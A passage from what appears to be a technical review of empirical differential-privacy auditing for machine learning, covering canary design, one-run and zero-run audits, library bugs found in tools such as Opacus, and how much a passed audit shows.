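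On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the audited ε from 0.69 to 4.96. With 1,000 records in the private dataset, the results were 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. An auditor who relied on the earlier figure of 0.69 would have underestimated the leakage from this algorithm's final model by a factor of at least seven. Crafted starting weights are plausible in practice, because developers often download a public model and fine-tune it privately, and whoever published that model chose the starting weights.

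The audits were less tight for stricter claims. At a claimed ε of 1, the averages were 0.08 and 0.00, partly because each audit used only 200 models. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also put every record in every batch, whereas real training uses small random batches. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) points out that with full batches, the worst-case ε is the same whether the attacker sees every model or only the last one. Hiding the intermediate models can therefore improve the worst-case guarantee only when batches are smaller, and the nearly tight audits did not test that case.

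To estimate how much it might help, Steinke and colleagues imagined a model whose loss is a straight-line function of its weights. The canary's gradient is then the same at every step, and the final model is simply the starting weights plus a sum of gradients and noise. If training lasts T steps and each batch includes the canary with probability q, the attacker has to tell apart two distributions:

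- without the canary: Gaussian noise with variance σ²T
- with the canary: the same noise, plus the number of batches that happened to include the canary

An attacker who sees only the total has to find the canary under the noise of all T steps, including those that left it out, whereas one who saw every step could examine each for traces of the canary. The ε for this simplified problem is easy to compute but only a rough guide for real networks, whose losses are not linear. Steinke and colleagues compared it with the standard proof and with audits of final models, using CIFAR-10 photographs and Gemma 2, a language model they fine-tuned on conversations.

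| Training | Batch size | Proved ε | Straight-line estimate | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches more than tripled the proved ε for Gemma 2 but hardly changed the other two numbers. This suggests that much of the proved ε reflects what an attacker could learn from the intermediate models. Neither of the two lower numbers is a guarantee that a developer could quote. Steinke and colleagues also built a malicious dataset that made the model keep a noisy record of every training step in its final weights. An audit of that final model alone matched the ε from the standard proof. They think such a case is very unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, nobody can prove a lower ε for final models in general without assuming something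 about the data or the model. Theorists have proved lower values for simpler losses, under conditions that neural networks do not meet.

The best canary also depends on what the auditor can see. Inserted gradients are the strongest choice if the auditor can see every training step. Steinke and colleagues got better results from ordinary mislabelled images when the auditor could see only the final model and the training data was real.

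### Canaries for language models

Developers of large language models had mostly tested for memorisation with random canaries, such as a string of 50 random tokens followed by another 50, and reported that their models memorised little. Yet other researchers kept extracting real training data from such models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the canaries. People who extract data look for whatever the model remembers best, while a random string may be hard for it to learn.

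Their canaries consist of an ordinary opening followed by a secret, usually a single token. They chose the secret in several ways:

- the rarest tokens in the training data
- pairs of tokens that are unlikely to follow each other
- the token that the model itself considers the least likely continuation
- a new token, added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries

New tokens work well because a language model stores a row of numbers for each token, and a row behaves very differently once training has updated it. The attack checks whether the model's loss on the canary is low.

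Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without differential privacy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the canaries left out of training, the attack caught 49.6% of their own canaries and 4.2% of the random ones. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on restaurant descriptions to predict every next word, the figures were 40.8% and 0.4%. Random guessing would have caught 1%, so a developer who relied on random canaries would have concluded that GPT-2 Large had memorized nothing.

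When GPT-2 was trained with differential privacy at a claimed ε of 4, their best canaries, which used new tokens, gave an audited ε of about 1. The audit used one training run and 1,000 canaries, a random half of which were in the training data. Random canaries gave an audited ε of exactly zero at 99% confidence in all four fine-tuning set-ups they tried. Even the new-token canaries needed favourable conditions. The model saw each one about 100 times. The audited ε was zero when the model saw each canary only about once, and also when training covered the canary's opening as well as its secret, as ordinary pretraining would.

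A new token is also something no real user would write. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) wanted canaries that look more like real data but still stand out. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on Enron emails and asked a version of the same model to write canaries in the form of realistic internal emails from a large American energy company around the year 2000. They set the sampling temperature high, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. At moderate settings the canaries are odd emails, and at the highest they look like gibberish, although each token still depends on the ones before it.

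These canaries beat five other kinds, including real emails and random tokens, at membership inference. The best amount of randomness depended on how many weights were trained. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and when that set was very small, the model memorized plain emails better than strange ones. With more trainable weights, the best sampling temperature went up. A canary has to be unusual enough to stand out but simple enough for the model to learn.

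In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model with DP-SGD but almost no noise. The formal guarantee was worthless, with a proved μ of about 13,000. They considered a measured μ above 1.35 worrying, equivalent to catching 75% of the members while wrongly flagging 25% of the non-members. Only the high-temperature canaries produced a measured μ above 1.35. An auditor using any of the other five kinds could have concluded that the model was reasonably private, although the comparison did not include Panda and colleagues' new-token canaries.

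Some companies never release the fine-tuned model and publish only text that it has generated. Mitchell and colleagues audited this case by generating 100,000 emails, fine-tuning a second model on them, and testing it for the canaries in the first model's training data. The second model can pick up small shifts in wording across the whole collection, even if no single email resembles a canary. Withholding the first model from the auditor reduced the leakage considerably, but the second model could still complete some of the canaries from their opening words.

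## Can a model that is trained only once, or already trained, be audited?

Most of the audits described so far retrain the model hundreds or thousands of times, which takes too much compute for all but small models. Treating every training step as a separate experiment reduces this to about two runs, but requires white-box access. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit any private training algorithm with a single run by testing thousands of canaries in the same model. Ordinary records can serve as canaries if necessary.

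### One coin per canary

A one-run audit goes as follows:

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one. Heads puts the canary in the training data and tails leaves it out.
2. Train the model once, on the ordinary data plus the canaries that came up heads.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how far training lowered the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
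5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

It isn't obvious that step 5 is possible. By group privacy, the bound for a thousand canaries together is a thousand times ε, which is too loose to rule anything out. The scores are also not independent, because they come from the same model. Earlier auditors who tested many records in one model assumed independence. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor doesn't need this assumption, because the coin flips are independent.

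Their argument takes the canaries one at a time. Suppose δ is zero and someone tells the auditor how all the earlier coins landed. The odds on the next coin are still even, so the usual limit for a single coin applies. The next guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1+e^ε), whatever happened with the earlier ones. If the auditor makes r guesses and W of them are correct, then for any number v,

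Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1+e^ε)) ≥ v] + a term in δ

The binomial is the number of heads in r flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε). When δ is zero, this bound is tight, because one algorithm reaches it exactly. That algorithm publishes every coin flip but reports each one incorrectly with probability 1/(1+e^ε).

Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, and ignore δ. If the developer claims ε = 1, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time, and the chance of 90 or more correct guesses is about 3 in 100,000, so the claim is almost certainly false. If the developer claims ε = 2, the limit is 88% per guess and the chance is about one in three, so the audit gives no reason to doubt the claim. At ε = 1.63, the limit is 83.6% and the chance is 5%, so the audited ε is 1.63 at 95% confidence. Without an allowance for luck, 90% accuracy would give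 ε = ln 9, or about 2.20.

As in classic audits, the audited ε has a ceiling. With 100 correct guesses out of 100, it would be 3.49. Raising the ceiling takes more canaries here, whereas classic audits need more models. In an idealised case with a true ε of 4 and 10,000 guesses, Steinke and colleagues calculated an audited ε of 3.87.

Real training gave looser results. The researchers audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canary gradients and white-box access. For claimed ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audited ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. The audited values are slightly too high because the researchers tried several numbers of guesses on the same data and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the confidence below 95%.

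An audit this loose catches only large errors. If a developer claimed ε = 4 and the code had ε = 8, this audit would have returned about 3.5, which does not contradict the claim. Black-box audits were even looser, because a few canaries gave too little evidence and the model could not memorise all of a larger set. Adding ordinary training data weakened the results further.

### What a single run can miss

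Some of this looseness is inherent in one-run auditing. With the right pair of datasets and enough runs, a classic audit can get arbitrarily close to the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that one-run audits can fall short of the true ε no matter how many canaries the auditor uses or how good the attack is. They illustrate this with three toy algorithms, none of which satisfies differential privacy for any finite ε when δ is zero.

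"Name and Shame" picks one record at random and publishes it. One person loses all privacy, but the auditor learns the result of only one coin flip. A random guess is right half the time, so at 95% confidence the auditor needs five correct guesses in a row to show any leak. Guesses about the other coins are pure luck, so making more of them moves the share of correct guesses towards 50%.

The "All or Nothing" algorithm publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. On average, the best auditor guesses correctly a fraction 1/2 + p/2 of the time. At p = 1%, that is 50.5%, and 99 out of 100 audits find nothing. Keinan and colleagues point out that any audit with only a few runs has this problem.

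The XOR algorithm takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. An attacker who knows every bit except one can work out the last bit, and differential privacy is meant to protect against this attacker. A classic auditor could hold the other bits fixed and guess the remaining bit correctly every time. In a one-run audit, the auditor sets all the bits at once by coin flips, so they learn nothing about any single bit from the published answer and guess correctly half the time. Keinan and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the effects of the canaries mix so thoroughly that nobody can separate them.

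Abstaining helps with the first problem because the auditor can guess about only the most exposed canaries, but there must be enough of them. Keinan and colleagues proved that a one-run audit approaches the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with nearly worst-case exposure grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries. Publishing each record separately with its own noise meets this condition, but publishing one total for all the records does not.

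Even then, the audited ε can converge slowly to the true value, partly because of δ. Steinke and colleagues considered 100,000 canaries, each with its own Gaussian noise and no interference between them. The exact ε was 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the best audited ε was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The guarantee allows an algorithm to expose each canary outright with probability δ, or an average of one canary per run. A contrived algorithm could expose 20 canaries in one run out of every 20 and none in the others. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for the possibility that the audited run was the one with 20 exposed canaries. Real training presumably doesn't behave like this, but Steinke and colleagues saw no obvious general way to rule it out.

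### Reducing interference

DP-SGD adds up gradients, so canaries can easily interfere with each other. An auditor who inserts gradients can avoid this by giving each canary its own coordinate, as Steinke and colleagues did. That limits the number of canaries to the number of weights, and Keinan and colleagues found that letting some canaries share a coordinate is worthwhile. In a simulation with 1,000 coordinates and a claimed ε of 2, one canary per coordinate gave an average audited ε of 0.49, while eight per coordinate gave 0.62. With more canaries, more of them get very clear scores by chance, and up to a point this outweighs the interference.

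They also proposed an adaptive audit. After each canary, the auditor learns the true answer and uses it to judge the next one. They proved that the resulting bound is still valid. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse as the number of canaries per coordinate rose past five, while the adaptive audit kept improving.

Black-box auditors insert records instead of gradients, so they can't assign coordinates. If two canaries are similar images, training on one also lowers the model's loss on the other, and a low loss no longer shows which one was included. *Detectability without Interference* introduces IBIS, a method for avoiding such overlaps. It starts with training images that, when included, strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect each other's. It then adjusts the pixels to make each canary easier to detect, with a penalty whenever the model represents two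 canaries in similar ways.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 canaries, this penalty cut the measured interference about tenfold. The share of included canaries that the attack caught rose from 11% to 31%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the excluded canaries. When the canaries were mislabelled images, the attack caught 22% of them, and when they were ordinary images it caught 5%, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the advantage over mislabelled images was much smaller, with 35% caught compared with 33%.

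An earlier approach designs canaries by working backwards through an entire training run to find how each pixel affects the audit. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a small network trained without differential privacy, then used the canaries to audit larger networks trained with DP-SGD. It reports more than twice the audited ε of standard canaries in some settings. When *Detectability without Interference* compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, the audit detected 15% of the older canaries at the same threshold, and they took 96 to 120 hours to make, against 1.2 hours for IBIS. But the two methods did about equally well in a separate test on a differentially private model, so the large improvement may not carry over to models that come with a privacy claim to check.

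Canaries can also interfere after training, because the usual attack ranks them against each other. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, instead compared each canary against itself and used synthetic canaries designed to be uncorrelated. They report that their black-box audit matches the best audits that use thousands of runs. They used a dataset built for the audit, so the result tests the training code and reveals little about a model trained on real data. For real data, they add a second training objective that makes the model encode which canaries it saw but slightly lowers its accuracy.

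### Using the scores themselves

The audits above lose information by turning each score into a yes, a no or an abstention. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves. In a white-box audit with inserted gradients, a canary's score is the sum of many noisy readings, taken across all the training steps, and such sums follow a bell curve very closely. They fit one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, allow for sampling error in both, and calculate ε from the two curves. The auditor doesn't choose a threshold, so can't bias the result by picking one that happens to do well by chance.

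They compared their audit with the original one and with a later one-run method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, which uses trade-off curves. All three audited the same CIFAR-10 training with a claimed ε of 8, first with correct code and then with three deliberate errors:

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
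| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as in the accounting | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the accounting | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit catches an error here only if its result is above 8. The original method misses all three errors, Mahloujifar's catches two, and the new one catches all three. The original method would have passed code whose true ε was nearly three times the claimed value.

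The drawback is that Agrawal and colleagues' confidence level is valid only if the scores follow bell curves, whereas the binomial theorem holds for any algorithm and any scores. They checked this assumption for their own training runs, and the three errors in the table change the position and width of the curves but not their shape. A different kind of bug might change the shape, and then the stated 95% confidence would no longer be reliable.

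### Auditing without coin flips

Even a one-run audit needs the developer's cooperation, because someone has to randomly decide, before training starts, which canaries to include. Outside researchers and regulators usually see a model only after its release, but they may still know some of what it was trained on. For example, a large language model's training data probably includes Wikipedia pages from before the training date and can't include pages written afterwards. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such records can replace canaries.

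They compare the earlier audits to randomised drug trials, where a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so any difference between the groups must come from the drug or from chance. An audit without coin flips is like an observational study of people who chose whether to take the drug, where the two groups may have differed from the start.

When a coin flip decides whether each canary goes into the training data, the auditor knows which canaries were included, and nothing in a canary's content hints at whether it was. With old and new Wikipedia pages, the auditor also knows which were in the training data, but a reader could often tell the two groups apart without looking at the model.

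Cebere and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same model, so its ε is zero. Suppose the known members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. An attack can tell them apart by vocabulary and topics. If it gets 90 out of 100 right, the binomial formula gives an "audited ε" of 1.63 for a model that contains no information about any book.

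Their correction uses the propensity score π(x), a tool from causal inference. Here it means the probability that a record with content x is a member, judging by the content alone. After the attacker has seen the model as well, the log-odds that the record is a member are

ln(π(x) / (1 − π(x))) + the model's contribution

If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, seeing the model can multiply the odds that an item was in the training data by at most e^ε. For a book with π = 0.8, those odds are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the model. With ε = 1, the model can raise them to at most 10.9 to 1, so the attack can be right up to 92% of the time. For a canary included by coin flip, the limit would be 73%.

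The simplest correction assumes the worst case for every record. If all the propensity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the content can contribute at most ln 4, or 1.39, to the measured ε. The auditor subtracts that amount, so an apparent ε of 1.63 becomes 0.24. This subtracts too much when most scores are near 0.5, so a second correction adjusts for each record separately. It randomly discards correct guesses, and is more likely to discard those that the record's content made easy. In the version Cebere and colleagues used in their experiments, a correct guess about a record with π = 0.99 is kept about one time in 99, and one with π = 0.6 is kept two times in three. The limits for an ordinary one-run audit then apply to the remaining guesses.

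### A correction that nobody can prove

The true propensity scores are unknown, so the auditor estimates them by training a classifier to separate members from non-members. The classifier is trained on separate examples, with features that don't come from the audited model, because features from that model could lead the auditor to mistake a real leak for a difference in content and subtract it. Overestimating the difference in content makes the audit overcautious, but if the classifier misses a difference, the audit counts some of it as leakage, which raises the audited ε and may produce a false accusation.

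No test can show that the classifier caught every difference between the two groups, so the correction, like a privacy claim under audit, can be refuted but not proved. A sceptic can refute it by training a classifier that separates the groups more accurately than the published scores allow. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the propensity model and the audit data along with the result. The guarantee is also weaker than in a one-run audit, because their method for handling uncertainty in the estimated scores is valid only for large samples, under conditions that auditors cannot check in practice.

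They tested the correction on a GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The members were passages from the training data, and the non-members were passages written by a second GPT-2. They measured leakage as μ, the distance between two bell curves, and used six classifiers for the propensity scores.

| Passes over the data | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected | Lower bound on μ, corrected |
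|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The uncorrected figures are two to four times as high as the corrected ones and are not valid bounds. The increase from row to row is more convincing than any single number. The attack probably did better as training went on because the model was memorising more. The difference between human and generated text can't explain the improvement, since the passages were the same each time.

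The correction works only if the two groups overlap. If the content alone always shows whether an example is a member, no audit of this kind can detect a leak. Generated non-members often fail for this reason, even when they look realistic. Classifiers could tell one set of artificial CIFAR-10 images from real ones with a score of 0.915 to 0.975, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cebere and colleagues had to build a better generator before they could run an audit.

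Official test sets can also be unsuitable. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, has a test set from the same camera locations as its training set, but classifiers still separated the two with a score of up to 0.847. Such a difference can make an audit overstate leakage. The dataset also contains many near-identical consecutive frames, which can have the opposite effect. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the test set, the model treats them alike, and the audit may report little leakage even though the model has memorised the scene.

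### Membership tests on language models

Outsiders who run membership tests on language models usually have no coin flips to rely on, so they face the same problem. Researchers had previously studied how often the Pythia models, a family of open language models, reproduce emails from the Enron collection in their training data, using emails from TREC, a spam-filtering corpus, for comparison. Cebere and colleagues checked whether this pair of collections would suit a privacy audit. Classifiers that saw only the emails, and never the model, could tell the two collections apart with scores close to 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have found a strong leak. After correction, the lower bound was zero. Pythia may still leak training data, but this comparison can't show it.

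Generating new Enron-style emails might not solve the problem either. Real emails quote each other, belong to long threads and mention the same people repeatedly. Emails generated one at a time would lack these connections, and an attack could use that to tell them from the real ones.

This is a reason to distrust very successful membership attacks on large language models when nobody randomised the training data. When Banaei and colleagues randomised it, their attack identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. If an attack does far better where training and non-training documents differ in date or source, the first thing to check is how well a classifier can tell them apart without access to the model.

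Some training data contains natural canaries. Cebere and colleagues mention work that uses unique identifiers such as cryptographic hashes, the long random-looking strings that programs use to label files. Anyone can generate new hashes from the same distribution, so a hash's content doesn't reveal whether it was in the training data. An outsider can therefore apply the usual one-run analysis to a finished model, but the result only measures how well the model has memorized random strings.

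## What have audits caught, and what does a passed audit show?

An audit that treats the training code as a sealed box can show that the code leaks too much, but not which line is at fault. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere and colleagues looked inside the box. Private software usually has a few functions that take in data and add noise to the result. All the code around them should behave the same way whatever the data. Their tool checks both parts by running a program on two neighbouring datasets:

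1. On the first dataset, record every call to a noise-adding function, including its input, its settings and its noisy output.
2. On the second dataset, reuse the same random numbers and make each noise-adding function return its output from the first run.
3. Check that the rest of the program did exactly the same thing both times. If it didn't, private data has leaked into code that should ignore it.
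4. Compare the inputs to each noise-adding function. If they differ by more than the programmer declared, the function adds too little noise.

Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. One extra record changes the doubled count by 2, and the tool reports the call where this happened. Because the tool freezes the noise, it needs only two runs on a table of about 200 made-up records. If a programmer doesn't trust the noise-adding functions, a slower version of the tool calls each one many times and estimates its privacy loss.

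### Thirteen violations in twelve libraries

Cebere and colleagues found their 13 violations even though they stopped at the first bug in each program. Most of the bugs were mundane. SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from a copy of the data but then ran its calculation on the original. Synthcity's formula for the amount of noise gave zero at one permitted setting, so the program published exact values. MOSTLY AI's software could run two noisy calculations on the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, and count only one. Private-PGM had the wrong noise limit. The original research code had the right one, and the error apparently entered when the code moved to a new package.

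Some of these bugs would be hard to find by attacking the output. The one in Synthcity appears only when two settings are equal, so an auditor who tested other settings would miss it. Several libraries also mishandled undefined values. Comparisons with an undefined value often return false, so a check for values that are too large can let an undefined value through.

The tool found no violations in the code it tested from Google, OpenDP and a few others. Cebere and colleagues say this doesn't prove the code correct. They tested only certain datasets and certain paths through each program, and random sampling could easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

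### When the proof covers a different algorithm

One of the bugs was in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, in a step that most privacy proofs leave out. After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, the code divides by the batch size, or by the expected batch size, which is the number of records N times the sampling probability q. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless, because an attacker could do the same division. But N depends on the dataset, so adding one record changes it to N + 1 and shrinks the noise slightly.

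Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, calculated how much an attacker can learn from the shrinkage. If the dataset has four records, adding a fifth makes the noise 20% narrower. A single noisy number would hardly reveal this, but DP-SGD adds separate noise to the gradient for every weight. With 26,000 weights, an attacker who knows the other records can measure the width of the noise to within about half a percent. The leak therefore grows with the number of weights, but the standard ε doesn't depend on that number.

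They audited a single training step of four published methods (DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage), using datasets of four and five images and 10,000 trials per audit. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. For three of them, the team rebuilt the training step with a different version of Opacus because the released code did not match the published descriptions. Opacus has changed its divisor over the years, so a training script's guarantee can depend on the installed version.

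Tiny datasets show this leak at its worst. Auditing large ones took too much computation, so Wang and colleagues calculated the guarantees instead. For the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, the guarantee for one step was still noticeably weaker than claimed with all 60,000 MNIST images. For DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size, it was close to the claim. The leak from one step is small in absolute terms, but training repeats it at every step. One more image among 60,000 narrows the noise by less than 0.002%, and even with 1.5 million weights an attacker can measure the noise's width only to within about 0.06%.

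Earlier auditors missed the problem because they examined the noisy sum before the division. Their results were correct for that part of the algorithm, but even a nearly tight audit of the sum doesn't test what the code does with it afterwards. To fix this, Cebere and colleagues recommend that users supply the dataset size themselves, if it is public, so that the code doesn't read it from private data.

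### When the guarantee answers a different question

Sometimes the code and the proof are both right, but the user misunderstands the guarantee. Suppose an attacker already knows that a patient's record was in the training data and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker has to tell apart two datasets that differ only in that diagnosis, which amounts to replacing one record with another. The ε for replacing a record can be up to twice the ε for adding or removing one, and most software, including Opacus, reports the ε for adding or removing.

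Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether attackers can really extract the additional information. Their strongest canaries are pairs of gradients that both have the maximum length C but point in opposite directions. Swapping one for the other moves the sum by 2C, whereas adding or removing a record moves it by at most C. In an artificial dataset where no other record contributed anything, the audited ε was above the add-or-remove bound and very close to the exact bound for replacements. (That bound was itself lower than twice the add-or-remove ε, so simply doubling the number is too pessimistic.)

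With real data, inserted gradients again gave values above the add-or-remove bound. Pradhan and colleagues then tried a weaker attack, swapping ordinary records, and trained 2,500 models for each audit. When they fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 photographs, this attack could also give values above the bound, mainly when each batch contained a large share of the data. When they trained a small network from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, it never did. A developer who wants to protect diagnoses or labels should still calculate ε for replacements, because an attacker may be able to do more than swap ordinary records.

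### Fast, complete and tight audits

Wang and colleagues found a fault in a step that faster audits had skipped. Annamalai and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off in their survey. They say an audit should be efficient (needing only one or two runs), end to end (the auditor leaves the system unmodified and looks only at its final output), and tight.

They reviewed 45 papers and found that audits had met all three aims only for simple algorithms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a statistic. Even there, the best method needs millions of canaries to be tight. For DP-SGD, auditors have had to give up at least one aim:

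| What the auditor tests | One or two runs | End to end | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noise addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DP-SGD on logistic regression | No | Yes | Yes |
| DP-SGD on a neural network, with a gradient inserted at every step | Yes | No | Yes |
| DP-SGD on a neural network, with only the final model visible | Yes | Yes | No |

The survey dates from 2025, when the best one-run audit of DP-SGD gave a lower bound of about 4.5 for a claimed ε of 8. Agrawal and colleagues have since reached 6.65, but they also inserted gradients and observed every training step, so their audit is not end to end.

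An audit that isn't end-to-end can miss faults in the steps it bypasses, such as the division by batch size. Code that leaks far more than claimed may pass if the audit isn't tight. Efficiency affects whether anyone can run the audit on a large model, and a developer who can do only a few runs will usually have to accept one of the other two weaknesses.

### How much a pass is worth

Annamalai and colleagues write that if the auditor fails to refute a claim, programmers and clients "can be assured" that the code satisfies it, at some level of confidence. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, pointed out that if their audit of Backpropagation Clipping had failed to refute the claim, this would not have confirmed that the method was private.

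In general, Tramèr and colleagues are right, because an audit's confidence level limits how often it flags correct code as faulty, but not how often it misses a real violation. The miss rate depends on the audit's power, which depends on the canary, the attack and the number of runs. For instance, the original one-run audit would have passed the code in which Agrawal and colleagues had nearly tripled the true ε.

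Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the code has a serious bug, and that the audit flags correct code 1% of the time.

| Chance that the audit catches the bug | Chance of a bug after a pass | Chance of a bug after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 71% |

If code fails even a weak audit, that is strong evidence against its privacy claim, because a single successful attack on a single pair of datasets is enough to refute the claim. Passing a weak audit provides little evidence that the claim is true, because the claim covers every attack and every pair of datasets.

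The survey's remark is reasonable if the audit is tight, and the survey comes close to saying so. It defines a tight audit as one that never underestimates the true privacy loss, and says that an audit which passes code leaking twice the claimed amount would not be very useful for finding bugs. For simple noise addition, theorists know the worst-case pair of inputs. An auditor can test that pair on the real code, using the developer's definition of neighbouring datasets and enough samples to get close to the true ε. A pass then means that any violation is probably small. Nobody can yet do all this for a neural network trained with DP-SGD, so a pass there justifies much less confidence.

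Auditors can make a pass more informative by planting errors to measure their audit's power to detect them, as Agrawal and colleagues did with three errors. If the same method then passes a developer's code, the code is unlikely to contain errors of those kinds and sizes. The pass is poor evidence about errors that nobody thought to plant. For example, few auditors would have planted the divisor error before someone noticed that the divisor depends on the dataset.

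### Defences that have no proof

Because DP-SGD makes models less accurate, some researchers have proposed privacy defences that come with no guarantee. The main evidence for such a defence is that membership inference attacks do badly against it, so the case for it depends on how reliable those tests are. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five such defences and found that all of them leaked much more than the usual tests suggest.

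The usual tests measure what share of all the training records an attack can identify, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. For example, a program that revealed only whether one particular person was in the data would look more private as the dataset grew, although that person would be just as exposed. Aerni and colleagues measured how uneven the leakage is in practice using 20,000 models, each trained without any defence on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the standard attack caught 4% of members overall, but it caught the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images tended to have wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land.

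Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so the study used 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed images. It trained 64 models per defence, with each canary in the training data for half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 for comparison. It also adapted the attacks and the canaries to each defence.

- **HAMP** scrambles the model's confidence scores but leaves the predicted label alone. The standard attack relies on those scores and caught only 2.1% of ordinary members. A simple attack that checks whether the model labels 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image correctly caught almost three times as many.
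- **SELENA** trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each image, the final model learns only from models that never saw it. This fails if the dataset contains a near-copy of the image, because a false label can leak through the copy. The attack caught 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when they had a duplicate.
- **Data-free distillation** trains the final model on synthetic images only. It looked like the most private of the five in the usual test, but the attack caught 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries, which made it the second worst.
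- **Self-supervised learning** first learns from images without labels, so mislabelled canaries are useless against it. Images from a different dataset worked much better, and an attacker with access to the model's internals caught up to 65% of them.
- **RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling too low. The standard attack was good enough here, once the team aimed it at mislabelled canaries.

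The attack's detection rate was from 2 to more than 50 times as high for canaries as for ordinary images, depending on the defence.

Aerni and colleagues then compared the five defences with two DP-SGD models trained with very little noise. One had 88% accuracy and a proved ε above 3,000, and the other had 91% accuracy and a proved ε above 100 million. These guarantees are worthless, but the models resisted the attacks better than any of the five defences. HAMP, the best of the five, was slightly less accurate than the 88% model and leaked ten times as much. Two of the defences were slightly more accurate than the DP-SGD models, at 92–93%, but leaked much more.

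The comparison used only one dataset, and it may make DP-SGD look better than it is. The team knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beat the standard one when the attacker sees only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audits of final models became much stronger when they chose the starting weights, so an attacker who can do this might narrow the gap. The results still count against the five defences, because the team's adapted attacks were fairly simple and it doesn't think it found the best ones.

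### Optimising against the audit

Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited ε as well as the proved one. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record during training and leaves out those that look like outliers. A record's score can depend on the other records only through the privately trained model. This restriction let them prove that neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, so the proved ε stays the same.

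The filter reduced the audited ε to nearly zero with hardly any loss of accuracy. These audits used many published types of canary, and the auditor inserted a record and saw only the final model. The filter also lowered the audited ε for canaries that Modi and colleagues designed to get past it. They suggest that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the theory predicts, or existing audits are too weak to detect what it leaks.

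Both explanations could be partly true. Auditors make canaries unusual so that they stand out, which also makes them easy to filter out. A removed record can't leave much of a trace in the model, so the protection for such records is probably real. The protection for the remaining records is harder to judge, because removing the most exposed records can leave others more exposed than before. Modi and colleagues checked for this and found no ordinary record that leaked at a rate comparable to the canaries' rate without the filter. This supports the more optimistic explanation, but only for the attacks they tried.

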